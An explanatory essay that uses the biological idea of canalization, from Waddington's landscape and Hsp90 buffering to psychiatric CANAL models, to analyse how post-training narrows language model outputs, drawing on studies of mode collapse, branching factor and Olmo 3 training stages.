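# Does post-training canalize the behaviour of language models, and is that good or bad for safety?

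## Canalization in biology and psychiatry, and how chatbots are trained

Canalization is the tendency of a system to reach the same outcome despite variation in its starting point, surroundings or make-up. The British biologist Conrad Hal Waddington introduced the word in 1942 to describe embryos, which usually grow into normal animals even though their genes differ and their conditions fluctuate. Researchers in psychiatry have since borrowed it for habits of thought that resist change. The concept is also a way to think about chatbots. A developer first trains a language model, a program that predicts text, on a vast collection of writing. The resulting base model can continue a text in almost any voice. Post-training, meaning all the later training, turns it into an assistant that answers in much the same manner whoever is asking and refuses certain requests.

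If post-training resembles canalization, it could both help and harm AI safety. Behaviour that returns to the same place after a disturbance should be easier to predict and test. But canalized organisms also carry differences that stay hidden until something disables the buffering, and a model with similar hidden tendencies could pass its tests and fail later. Few language model researchers use the word canalization, so the comparison is an analogy, and judging it requires some detail about the biology.

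### Waddington's landscape

Waddington claimed in 1942 that natural selection adjusts development to produce "one definite end-result regardless of minor variations in conditions". A decade later, in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, he named two sources of disturbance that development can absorb: "slight abnormalities of the genotype or of the external environment". The genotype is an organism's set of inherited genes, and the phenotype is the body that grows from it and, by extension, the organism's behaviour.

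Waddington wrote of an "epigenetic landscape" as early as 1940, but the familiar picture dates from 1957. A ball sits at the top of a slope that branches into valleys. The ball's position represents the developing organism's current state, and its roll downhill represents the passage of time. Each valley is a path that development tends to follow, ending in a particular tissue or form. If something nudges the ball sideways, the valley walls return it to the floor. Steeper walls represent stronger canalization. A big enough push sends the ball over a ridge, and it then rolls down the neighbouring valley just as reliably.

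So the picture implies that disturbances have little effect until they pass a threshold, and then a large one. This is roughly true of changes to Fgf8, a gene that helps shape the face. The face keeps its normal form as long as the gene's activity stays above about 40 percent of its usual level.

Environmental disturbances such as heat or poor food push the ball, while mutations change the landscape itself, because genes determine its shape. Buffering against mutation means that many different sets of genes produce nearly the same valley. A system could in principle be buffered against one kind of disturbance but not the other. Some biologists expect the two kinds of buffering to occur together, since a mechanism that absorbs heat damage may also absorb the effects of a faulty gene, but this probably depends on the mechanism. A claim that a trait is canalized should therefore name the disturbance.

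Canalization also differs from plasticity, the capacity of one genotype to produce different phenotypes in different environments. Waddington's best-known experiment turned a plastic trait into a canalized one. He exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, and about 40 percent of them grew wings without a certain cross-vein. He bred from those flies, repeating the heat shock in each generation, and eventually flies without the vein appeared even without the heat. He called this genetic assimilation and described it as the formation of a new valley.

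Other geneticists accepted the result but proposed a simpler explanation. Many genes each contribute a little towards losing the vein, which disappears once the total passes a threshold. Heat lowers the threshold. Selective breeding then gathers the contributing variants into the same flies until their total passes even the normal threshold. This explains Waddington's results without a landscape. Because several mechanisms fit the landscape description, behaviour that matches it is not enough to identify the mechanism at work.

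### What happened when the buffer failed

Decanalization is the loss of stability under a disturbance, after which hidden variation appears. The standard example is an experiment Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist published in 1998.

They worked with Hsp90, a chaperone, which is a protein that binds to other proteins and helps them keep a working shape. *The Hsp90 Capacitor, Developmental Remodeling, and Evolution* (Rutherford, Hirate and Swalla, 2007) explains that Hsp90 is unusual because cells keep a lot of it even without stress, up to 1 or 2 percent of all their soluble protein. Under these conditions it mostly helps a particular group of proteins, called its clients, many of which carry the signals that direct growth. Under heat or other stress, damaged proteins accumulate and Hsp90 binds to those as well. Cells make more Hsp90 in response, but there can still be too little for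 the clients.

Rutherford and Lindquist reduced the supply of Hsp90 directly. A fly with two defective copies of the Hsp90 gene does not develop, but a fly with one has about half the normal Hsp90 activity and usually becomes a fertile adult. According to Science News' *Evolutionary Shocker?* (2002), about 5 percent of the flies with one defective copy had physical abnormalities, such as misshapen or missing eyes, stubby wings, deformed legs, and antennae growing in the wrong places. The offspring of flies raised on food containing geldanamycin, a drug that blocks Hsp90, had similar defects.

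Which deformity appeared depended on the strain of fly, and deformed flies had offspring with similar deformities. Random damage would not vary by strain or be inherited, so the results show more than that flies need Hsp90 to develop properly. When the researchers selectively bred flies with a particular deformity, it became more common and soon appeared in flies whose Hsp90 worked normally. The genetic differences behind it had apparently already been present, in both wild populations and laboratory stocks.

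Rutherford and colleagues describe two ways these mutations could have stayed hidden. In the direct route, a mutation makes a protein slightly unstable, but the protein still folds correctly while chaperones are plentiful. They think Hsp90 more often works indirectly. In that case the mutation is in another protein, which works with Hsp90's clients to pass on a developmental signal. As long as the signal is strong, a slightly weak partner makes no difference, because development responds only to whether the signal passes a threshold. When Hsp90 runs short, the whole pathway weakens, and the signal falls below the threshold in flies with the weak partner. Until then the mutations have no visible effect for natural selection to act on, so they can accumulate. This is why biologists compare Hsp90 to a capacitor, the electrical component that stores charge and then releases it.

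*Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map* calls the idea that Hsp90 is a universal buffer the initial interpretation, but there are others. One is that selection removes variants that cause harm while Hsp90 is working normally. The variants that remain have no visible effect in normal conditions but may still cause harm in others. Both accounts predict that stress will reveal hidden effects. They disagree about new mutations, whose effects a true buffer should also mute but which selection has not yet had time to filter. Some of the 1998 variation may itself have been new, because losing Hsp90 may activate transposable elements, stretches of DNA that move around the genome and create mutations.

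### When buffering helps and when it hurts

In a steady environment, buffering helps an organism that suits its surroundings by keeping its form unchanged despite small variations in temperature or genes. Buffering becomes a disadvantage when the environment shifts, because the old form keeps appearing although it no longer fits, and selection has little visible variation to act on. If the new conditions are also stressful enough to overwhelm the buffering, a lot of variation appears at once, most of it harmful.

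The main dispute about the capacitor idea has been over how harmful the released variation is. Sceptics argued that deformed flies could never prosper, so releasing hidden variation could not help a species adapt. *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change* (Carey, Gorman and Rutherford, 2006) tested the deformed-eye trait in six closely related lines of flies bred for or against it. The trait's frequency differed by up to 120-fold between lines, but viability, lifespan and competitive fitness did not measurably differ. This is evidence against the claim that such traits are always harmful, though it doesn't show that they are ever beneficial.

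An experiment on flour beetles comes closer. In *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025) suppressed Hsp90 in male pupae and, two generations later, found abnormally small eyes in 32 of 757 adults. Nobody had seen the trait in that population before. It persisted in later generations with normal Hsp90, and they traced it to a gene involved in eye development. Under an ordinary cycle of light and dark, small-eyed beetles and their normal-eyed siblings had about the same number of offspring (an average of 21.0 and 20.4 per pair). Under constant light, small-eyed pairs averaged 24.3, about a third more than the 18.3 for normal-eyed pairs. But Sayed and colleagues accept that the vast majority of traits released this way in animals are detrimental.

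The claim that organisms evolved buffers *in order to* release variation at useful moments goes further. *Hsp90 depletion goes wild*, a commentary on this research, distinguishes a narrow reading, in which Hsp90 contributes to an organism's resistance to mutation, from a more expansive one, in which disturbing Hsp90 promotes evolution. The expansive reading is harder to defend because, although a rare individual may benefit from a strange new form, most that express one are harmed by it, and selection for a benefit to the group is weak. Lindquist herself called any influence on evolution "accidental", a side effect of the protein's ordinary work. The narrow reading seems much safer, and it is enough to show that a population that looks uniform under normal conditions can contain a good deal of hidden variation.

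### Mental illness as a valley that is too deep

The psychiatric version of canalization uses the same landscape but changes what rolls through it. *Canalization and plasticity in psychopathology* (Carhart-Harris, Chandaria and colleagues, 2022) starts from the finding that people with one psychiatric diagnosis are more likely to have others. The correlations look as if a single factor lies behind all the diagnoses. The group, which includes the neuroscientist Karl Friston, proposes that this factor is canalization. Their theory is now known as the CANAL model.

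It relies on a view of the brain as a system that predicts its inputs and revises its beliefs when the predictions fail. Each belief has a precision, the inverse of its variance, which measures how confidently the brain holds it. In the simplest statistical case, evidence with precision *b* moves a belief with precision *a* a fraction *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the way towards the evidence, so a belief nine times as precise as the evidence moves only a tenth of the way. On the landscape, precision corresponds to the curvature of a valley. Carhart-Harris and colleagues compare canalization to a river carving its own bed, where each passage deepens the channel and makes the next passage along it more likely.

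In their account, a person under adversity finds a way of thinking or acting that reduces distress, and repetition entrenches it until it no longer responds to new circumstances. Depression is their main example. Someone who expects the worst may withdraw from other people and so miss experiences that might have corrected the expectation. They explain addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder in a similar way. As a remedy, they propose psychedelic drugs, which they argue temporarily flatten the landscape, so that a person with suitable support can settle into a different valley as the effect fades. The article is theoretical, and they offer the mechanism as a hypothesis to test.

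They do not regard canalization as bad in itself. Learning any skill involves it, and a dedicated musician or scholar may be highly canalized without being ill. They say that judging whether a particular case is harmful requires knowing which trait is canalized, how strongly, under what conditions it first developed, and whether those conditions have changed. These questions apply fairly well to other systems, and I would not expect a general verdict on canalization to hold up without considering them.

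In Astral Codex Ten's *The First Canal Paper*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander pointed out a gap in the theory. If too much canalization causes mental illness, one would expect too little to cause some as well. The original group concedes that conditions marked by disinhibition, such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), are challenging cases for the model.

### Two landscapes instead of one

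*Deep CANALs* (Juliani, Safron and Kanai, 2024) tries to fill that gap with ideas from machine learning. It argues that the CANAL model conflates two landscapes, and that each can be too rigid or too loose.

Their example is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps an internal state. At each step it computes a new state *h*ₜ from the previous state *h*ₜ₋₁ and the current input *x*ₜ, using a rule that depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights *θ*. The first landscape, which they call Type A or inference, describes how the state changes from moment to moment while the weights stay fixed. The second, Type B or learning, describes how the weights change with experience over a longer period. The weights and the current surroundings together determine the shape of the inference landscape.

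One example from Juliani and colleagues is a person's view of their own body. On a given afternoon, the person may get stuck in a harsh self-assessment and be unable to think their way out, which corresponds to a deep valley in the inference landscape. Whether months of kinder experience would make such afternoons rarer depends on the learning landscape. Juliani and colleagues compare the difference between the two landscapes to the one psychologists draw between a state and a trait.

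| Landscape | What changes | Too much canalization | Too little canalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (Type A) | Activity, from moment to moment | The same response whatever the context ("overfitting") | Responses used inconsistently ("underfitting") |
| Learning (Type B) | Weights, over a longer period | Inability to learn from new experience ("plasticity loss") | Loss of what earlier learning had achieved ("catastrophic forgetting") |

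The terms in quotation marks come from machine learning, and the learning row uses them in their usual sense. Plasticity loss is a measured decline in a network's ability to adapt when its task changes. Catastrophic forgetting is the opposite failure, in which training on a new task erases what the network learned from the old one. The inference row uses the terms somewhat more loosely. Overfitting normally means that a network does well on its training examples and badly on unfamiliar ones, which is related to getting stuck in a stereotyped response but not the same.

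Separate landscapes for inference and learning can describe a system that is rigid in one and loose in the other, which a single scale of rigidity cannot. A system that is rigid only in its inference may behave badly when circumstances change, but it can still learn to adapt. One that is rigid in both probably needs outside help, and Juliani and colleagues put major depression and addiction in this group. They tentatively put ADHD and autism where inference is loose and learning is rigid, and Alzheimer's disease where both are loose. They suggest that schizophrenia may combine stereotyped inference with a loss of responses that the person could once use. The landscapes also affect each other. A person with a narrow set of responses has fewer of the varied experiences that would teach new ones, even if they are still able to learn.

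Whether canalization is desirable also depends on the part of the system. The early stages of adult vision are canalized in both senses, which is desirable because the basic statistics of the visual world hardly change over a lifetime. Flexibility is more valuable when the surroundings are more likely to change. Juliani and colleagues draw on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to make this point. Some of these programs are rewarded for varying their choices as well as for scoring well, which makes them less likely to get stuck with an outdated strategy when conditions change.

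The assignment of disorders is the weakest part, and its proponents call it provisional. Alexander objects that computational neuroscientists usually treat autism as a disorder of overfitting, which is nearly the opposite of its position here. If the scheme can accommodate opposite placements of the same condition, the placements are not much of a test. His summary on Astral Codex Ten also contains a slip. One passage describes excessive plasticity as too much canalization during training and excessive stability as too little, which reverses the definition in *Deep CANALs*. In the paper, canalization on the learning landscape means loss of plasticity, and too little of it leads to forgetting.

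The distinction between the landscapes does not depend on the psychiatry, and it fits language models better than people. Alexander notes that humans learn and act at the same time, with no clear line between the two. In most chatbots the two are separate, because training changes the weights and ordinary use does not.

### How a language model writes, and how developers train it

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model computes a score *z*ᵢ for every token *i* in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

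*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A single different draw early on can therefore make two answers to the same question diverge.

*T* is the temperature, which controls how often the model picks tokens other than the highest-scoring one. Suppose two tokens have scores that differ by 2. At a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring token is about 7 times as likely as the other. At 0.5 it is about 55 times as likely, and at 2 it is less than 3 times as likely. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a model's answers more alike without changing the model, whereas post-training changes the model's weights and, through them, the scores.

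The first stage of training produces the **base model**. A program shows the model vast amounts of text and adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that comes next. The penalty at each step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so confident mistakes are penalized most. Because the text comes from many writers, the model keeps the penalty low by spreading probability over the continuations that different writers might have produced. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or it may add more questions, as if completing an exam paper.

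The next stage is **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, in which developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to imitate the answers. The calculation is the same as before, but there is far less data and a much narrower range of voices. The model picks up the format and tone of an assistant. Some of the answers decline harmful requests, and the model learns to imitate those too.

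**Preference training** uses comparisons instead of examples to copy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. They fit it so that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A)). The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this can push the model towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers commonly maximize

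average reward − *β* × (distance from the SFT model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. A large *β* keeps the model close to where it started. A small one lets it concentrate on whatever the reward model favours, which is one suspected route to diversity collapse, the fall in variety among a model's answers after post-training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It trains on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

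Developers also apply **reinforcement learning** to tasks with checkable results. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, usually after writing out its reasoning at length, and a program checks the answer or runs the tests. Training then makes successful attempts more likely. Developers use similar methods to train models as agents, which complete tasks by using software tools over many steps. The order of the training stages varies between companies, and developers often repeat or mix them.

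## What would count as canalization in a language model

Post-trained chatbots often give similar answers, but similarity alone does not show canalization. Flies that grow up at one steady temperature may look alike because nothing disturbed them. In the study behind the Fgf8 result, *Developmental nonlinearity drives phenotypic robustness* (Green, Fish and colleagues, 2017), canalization means that each disturbance has a smaller effect, however common disturbances are.

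Biologists therefore introduce a disturbance and measure what changes. As *The phenotypic variance gradient* explains, they raise animals with the same genotype in different environments, or animals with different genotypes in the same environment. A researcher can run similar experiments on a language model by changing either the input or the weights and holding the other fixed.

### Four tests

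Applied to a chatbot, the word could refer to any of four findings:

1. Repetition: answers to one prompt vary little when a user sends it many times.
2. Rewording: answers vary little across prompts that differ in ways that should not matter.
3. Recovery: after something pushes the model off course, it returns to its usual pattern.
4. Retraining: further training changes the behaviour only with difficulty.

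The repetition, rewording and recovery tests belong to the inference landscape, because the weights stay fixed throughout. The retraining test belongs to the learning landscape. Rewording, recovery and retraining all test robustness. Repetition involves no disturbance, so it measures only how narrow the answers are.

Testing whether a behaviour survives rewording requires deciding which differences in the prompt should not matter. Adding "please" to "pick a number" should not change the answer, but adding "between 20 and 30" should. Recovery from a disturbance has to be tested within one conversation, while the disturbing text is still there, because opening a new chat removes it. Resistance to retraining has to be measured by comparison, such as how many examples it takes to change this behaviour and how many to change another.

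Work on gene networks suggests keeping the tests separate rather than combining them into one score. Kadelka (2025), in *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks*, compares several mathematical measures of canalization in models where each gene is either on or off. Across all the rules with four inputs, two of the measures had a correlation of 0.958 but ranked some rules differently. Kadelka recommends treating canalization as several related properties. Juliani and colleagues likewise treat their two landscapes separately, although rigidity in one often goes with rigidity in the other. They also think it is a mistake to call a whole brain canalized, since its parts differ, and the same caution applies to a whole model.

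### Two models that pick a number

Suppose model A answers "7" to every wording of "pick a number", while model B answers "7" 97 percent of the time to one wording and "3" 97 percent of the time to another. Someone who tried only one wording would find the two models almost equally consistent. Two of model B's answers to the same wording match about 94 percent of the time (0.97 × 0.97), but two answers to different wordings match at most 6 percent of the time. Model B therefore passes the repetition test but fails the rewording test, while model A passes both.

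Information theory divides the variety in a model's answers along the same line:

total variety = average variety within a wording + variety due to the wording

Suppose both wordings are equally common and model B's remaining 3 percent always goes to the other number. Its total entropy is 1 bit, the same as a coin toss, with 0.19 bits from variation within each wording and 0.81 from the difference between wordings. Model A has zero for both. A fair die would have 2.58 bits within each wording and zero between them, because wording does not affect its result. But the die has no usual answer, and the repetition test is still useful for detecting that, even though it does not measure robustness.

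Real models resemble both A and B. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked small open models for a random integer and calculated the exact probability of each answer. One request format let the model begin its reply freely, and another started the reply with "Answer: ". For numbers from 1 to 30, Google's gemma-3-4b-it chose 17 with a probability above 0.99 in both formats. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B chose 12 with a probability of 0.81 in one format and 15 with a probability of 0.99 in the other. The wording of the request was the same in both formats, so this tested the Google model against only a very small change. Changing the language is a larger disturbance, and *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that the variety of such answers differed between languages and was greatest in Japanese.

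### Other reasons for similar answers

A low sampling temperature also makes answers repeat, and almost any model passes the repetition test when the temperature is near zero. This uniformity can be fragile. Ansari ran the same models on two machines that round numbers differently. When the software always took the top token, their answers matched in 93.6 percent of cases. In the rest, the answers could be entirely different, because the rounding changed which of two nearly tied options came out on top.

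A tester can rule out temperature by setting it to 1 and looking at the model's own probabilities. Ansari did this for 15 pairs of base and post-trained models, and in every pair the post-trained model was further from an even spread. Raising the temperature does not simply reverse the change. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that post-trained models still favoured "7" after an adjustment of this kind. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), a temperature of about 1.9 gave a model's text roughly the same entropy as its training data, but the text had a different distribution and lower quality. One reason is that post-training can change which token ranks first, while temperature cannot, because it rescales all the scores together. In Ansari's data, the most probable number for Llama-3.1-8B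 changed from 25 to 14 after post-training.

Overfitting is different again. A model that has memorized a reply to one exact wording and gives a different reply to the next is overfitted, and it fails the rewording test. If model A still says "7" when a user asks for a number between 20 and 30, it is rigid in the way Juliani and colleagues mean when they compare canalization to overfitting. Good results on familiar wordings don't show which kind of model one has. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on new inputs.

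A model's answers can also become less varied because it makes fewer mistakes. A weak model gives several answers to 7 × 8, while a good one always gives 56, however the user words the question. To detect narrowing beyond this, researchers can use questions with several good answers or compare only the correct answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the correct answers of the Olmo 3 models. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 percent of the lost variety was also missing among the correct answers, so most of the loss was real narrowing. In mathematics the share was 57 to 64 percent. On one programming test it was below 10 percent, so nearly all the loss came from removing errors.

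Accuracy scores do not capture this distinction. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that can produce only one solution and a model that can produce ten get the same score if their *p* is the same. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained one small model in two ways and found that the correct solutions from one version were about 15 percent less varied in wording. Success rates with 8 or 32 attempts did not reliably distinguish the two versions.

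Models can also converge on a wrong answer. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most frequent of 16 answers did worse than taking the model's single top answer.

Finally, a good principle can yield varied answers. A doctor who always recommends what suits the patient gives different patients different advice. Anyone claiming canalization therefore has to specify whether the answers or the principle behind them have become fixed. Similar wording does not reliably show either. On contested questions, one line of Olmo 3 models gave answers that had converged in phrasing but still contradicted each other. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

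Post-training changes the typical answer as well as how much the answers vary. *Chaperones, Canalization, and Evolution of Animal Forms* uses the term "canalization" only for a fall in variance without a shift in the average. By that standard, the move from 25 to 14 is not canalization, even if the variance also fell.

### Where the analogy is weak

Each fly in a wild population carries its own mutations, but every copy of a chatbot has the same weights, so a model has no population of genotypes. The nearest equivalent may be a set of models trained from different random starting weights, which *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found to develop in remarkably similar ways. Another candidate is the set of models from different companies. Ansari's results do not look like canalization at that level, because each post-trained model tends to concentrate on one number, but the number differs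 between models. For the range 1 to 30, the most common favourite was 17, which led in only 14 of 33 cases.

So the closest match to hidden variation in a language model is behaviour that one model could produce but almost never does, rather than differences between individuals. That definition needs a practical cut-off, because a model gives some probability to almost any text. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) therefore considers what is accessible with a given sampling method and amount of computing. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per answer would probably not appear in a test of a thousand answers, but it would appear about a thousand times in a billion answers.

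*Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* defines canalization as "evolved robustness", meaning that selection favoured the stability itself. In language model training, developers choose the examples and rewards, which is why the LessWrong essay *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* compares training to breeding dogs. If developers reward good answers without deliberately varying the prompts, any resulting robustness is a by-product. Training on many rewordings of the same request, or on attempted jailbreaks, is closer to selection for stability, so the biological term fits it better than it fits post-training in general.

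The most important difference for safety is that attackers deliberately search for disturbances. Embryos meet heat and poor food largely by chance, so it makes sense to measure how well they develop on average. A jailbreaker needs only one prompt that works and can try thousands. West and Potts illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors, using an opponent that could see how likely the model was to make each move. The large Llama base model lost 49 percent of its rounds and won 34 percent. Meta's post-trained version lost 67 percent and won 17 percent, because its moves were more predictable. A model that withstands random rewording may still do badly against someone who studies how it behaves.

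*Drawing a Waddington landscape to capture dynamic epigenetics* (2016) calls the landscape picture a useful teaching aid but warns that a two-dimensional surface cannot realistically represent a system with many genes. The warning applies at least as strongly to language models, which have billions of weights.

### When the label would be wrong or idle

A behaviour is not canalized if it looks uniform but changes with trivial rewording, as model B's does. It is also not canalized if the post-trained model is no more stable than its base model under the same disturbances. This second case is easy to miss, because strange behaviour after a jailbreak or further training looks like the failure of a buffer even if post-training never created one.

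Richardson, Uppendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness*, explain why that inference fails in biology. As in the rival account of Hsp90, selection may already have filtered the existing mutations to suit the normal gene. Replacing that gene with another version can then reveal the effects of some of these mutations, even if the new version buffers just as well. A fair comparison therefore needs new mutations, which selection has not yet filtered.

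In a yeast experiment, researchers deleted the gene HTZ1 from copies of 79 lines that had accumulated mutations under very little selection. The effect of the deletion depended on the line, so the deletion did interact with hidden mutations. But as a group, the lines without the gene varied no more in cell shape than the lines with it. The gene did reduce variation among genetically identical cells, so it buffered cells against non-genetic disturbances but not against mutations.

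For a chatbot, prompts on which the developer has already found and fixed failures are like mutations already filtered by selection. The post-trained model will handle them well for that reason alone. A better test would apply the same new disturbances to both the base model and the post-trained model, with the disturbances chosen without reference to either.

A program that prints "7" for every input would pass the repetition and rewording tests, but calling it canalized would explain nothing. Kadelka's formal definition excludes such constant functions, and the same rule makes sense here. Calling model A canalized is informative only if the model can give other numbers when the question requires them.

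The stability might have a simpler explanation. Suppose a model chooses between refusing and complying, and the score for refusing is 5 points higher. At a temperature of 1 it refuses 99 percent of the time, and a disturbance that takes 2 points off the lead lowers this to 95 percent. If the lead were 1 point, the same disturbance would cut refusals from 73 percent to 27 percent. The first model is more stable because it is on a flat part of the curve relating the lead to the probability of refusing, not because anything corrects the disturbance. Green and colleagues explain the stability of the face in the same way when Fgf8 activity is above the threshold. If the size of the lead predicted every failure, there would be little reason to describe the behaviour in terms of valleys.

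Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, proposes a similar check for recovery, which compares the smallest push on the model's internal activity that gets it out of a behaviour with the smallest push that gets it in. If the two are about equal, the ordinary influence of the preceding text is a sufficient explanation. If leaving is harder only for behaviours that safety training reinforced, such as refusing or apologizing, and the exit is gradual, the training itself is probably the explanation. A gradual exit from all kinds of behaviour would suggest that the model is following the text it has already written. Kelly would infer a real valley only if leaving were harder even for neutral habits such as wordiness, and if small pushes did almost nothing until a larger one caused a sudden change. Kelly reports no measurements.

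## How post-training narrows a model's outputs

### How language models got the label "mode collapse"

The term "mode collapse" comes from research on image generators, some of which learn to produce only a few kinds of picture. In 2022 Janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI company Conjecture, applied the term to text-davinci-002, a post-trained model from OpenAI. Each time Janus asked "are bugs real?", the model replied in nearly the same words that the question had no single answer. It gave many of those words a probability above 99 percent. An older OpenAI base model gave much more varied replies.

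Janus first blamed RLHF, as did many readers, but then learned that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned this model on highly rated examples, which is closer to SFT. In 2023, a follow-up from Conjecture compared the model with its base model and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. On the handful of prompts tested, the RLHF model showed no consistent loss of variety, and on one prompt the base model had the lowest entropy. So the best-known early case was not evidence against RLHF in particular.

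Part of the disagreement was about what to measure. The follow-up measured next-token probabilities, and critics replied that a model can vary the wording of each sentence and still reach the same outcome every time. In an earlier, extreme case, OpenAI researchers rewarded a model for positive sentiment, and its stories then led to a wedding party whatever the prompt. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the variety of next tokens from the variety of whole answers, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

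Robert Kirk and colleagues produced more systematic evidence in 2023. They found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts, according to Karouzos and colleagues. The loss across prompts matters for the canalization analogy because it means different starting points lead to more similar results. This loss could also be a fault if the prompts called for different answers.

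### Counting the plausible next tokens

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure narrowing with the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

*B* = exp(*H*/*N*)

*H* is the entropy of the whole answer, calculated with natural logarithms, and *N* is the answer's length in tokens. *B*, the branching factor, is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same average uncertainty per token. A model that chooses evenly among 12 tokens at every step has a branching factor of 12, and one that always writes the same thing has a branching factor of 1. Small differences in *B* compound because the effective number of different answers is *B* to the power *N*. For a 20-token answer, that number is about a million at a branching factor of 2 and about 38 at 1.2.

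Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta's open models, on tasks ranging from exam questions to short stories. Overall, the post-trained versions had a branching factor 2 to 5 times lower. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could fall tenfold, from about 12 to 1.2. Post-training affected the branching factor more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

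These figures come from sampling at a temperature of 1, after discarding the least likely tokens. The gap can be much smaller in other conditions. On science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model had a branching factor of 1.31 and the post-trained version had one of 1.28. A low temperature also narrows the base model's outputs, which leaves less variation for post-training to remove.

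In the same experiment, the 70-billion-parameter base model lost 19 percent of its accuracy when sampling moved from those cautious settings to the loosest ones. The post-trained version lost only 3 percent, because narrowing had left it few plausible alternatives to sample. Post-training gave less protection in the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, where the base model lost 31 percent and the post-trained one lost 20 percent.

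Some narrowing happens without any post-training. In base and post-trained models alike, the branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer, even if the prompt is a string of random characters. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of the text with random tokens and let each model continue. The branching factor jumped and then declined again in both kinds of model. So a model's own earlier text limits what it is likely to write next, and post-training adds to this by lowering the whole curve and making the early decline steeper. (The branching factor counts options without identifying them, so the renewed decline does not show that a model returned to its earlier behaviour.)

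Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training works largely by steering the model towards openings such as "Sure", after which even a base model would have few plausible continuations. They tested this by having the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model write answers with help from a small post-trained model, which supplied one word whenever the base model's top choice for the next token had a low probability. Most of these interventions came early, and the base model's branching factor soon dropped. The base model could therefore already produce a narrow range of outputs, and needed only a few words in the style of an assistant to do so.

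This is good evidence that the narrow paths exist before post-training, but weaker evidence that post-training does nothing else. The helper intervened exactly where the base model was least certain, and a short opening could produce a similar branching factor without producing similar answers.

### Which stage of training removes the variety

Karouzos and colleagues tried to find where in training the loss of variety occurs. They studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release the weights from each training stage. All 13 have about 7 billion parameters and descend from the same base model. Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which included summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. The researchers used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Their main measure of variety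 was the average distance between these lists.

The versions belong to three lines: Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. Think models reason at length before answering, while Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

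| Olmo 3 line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

The training data could plausibly explain the difference at the SFT stage. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct data came from a wider range of sources. SFT trains a model to reproduce the distribution of its examples, so training on examples from two similar models produces a model with a narrow range of outputs.

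The table does not show that SFT for the Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base model. That Think model had already lost 62 percent of the variety, and training on the broader data reduced the loss to 38 percent. SFT had narrowed the model, then widened it again when the examples changed. In separate experiments, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that SFT left answers either less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning could correct the variety in either direction.

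The Olmo comparison can't isolate the number of teachers as the cause, because the two datasets also differed in content and format. Karouzos and colleagues did rule out one alternative explanation, that writing out the reasoning makes the final answers alike. When they forced the Think models to skip the reasoning, on tasks with checkable answers, accuracy fell by 8 to 32 percent but variety did not return.

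Both longer lines ended with about a third of the original variety. Karouzos and colleagues take this as a sign that data affect when variety is lost more than how much is lost. That inference seems shaky to me because the Instruct line started from the Think line's weights. Two lines trained separately from the base model would be a better test.

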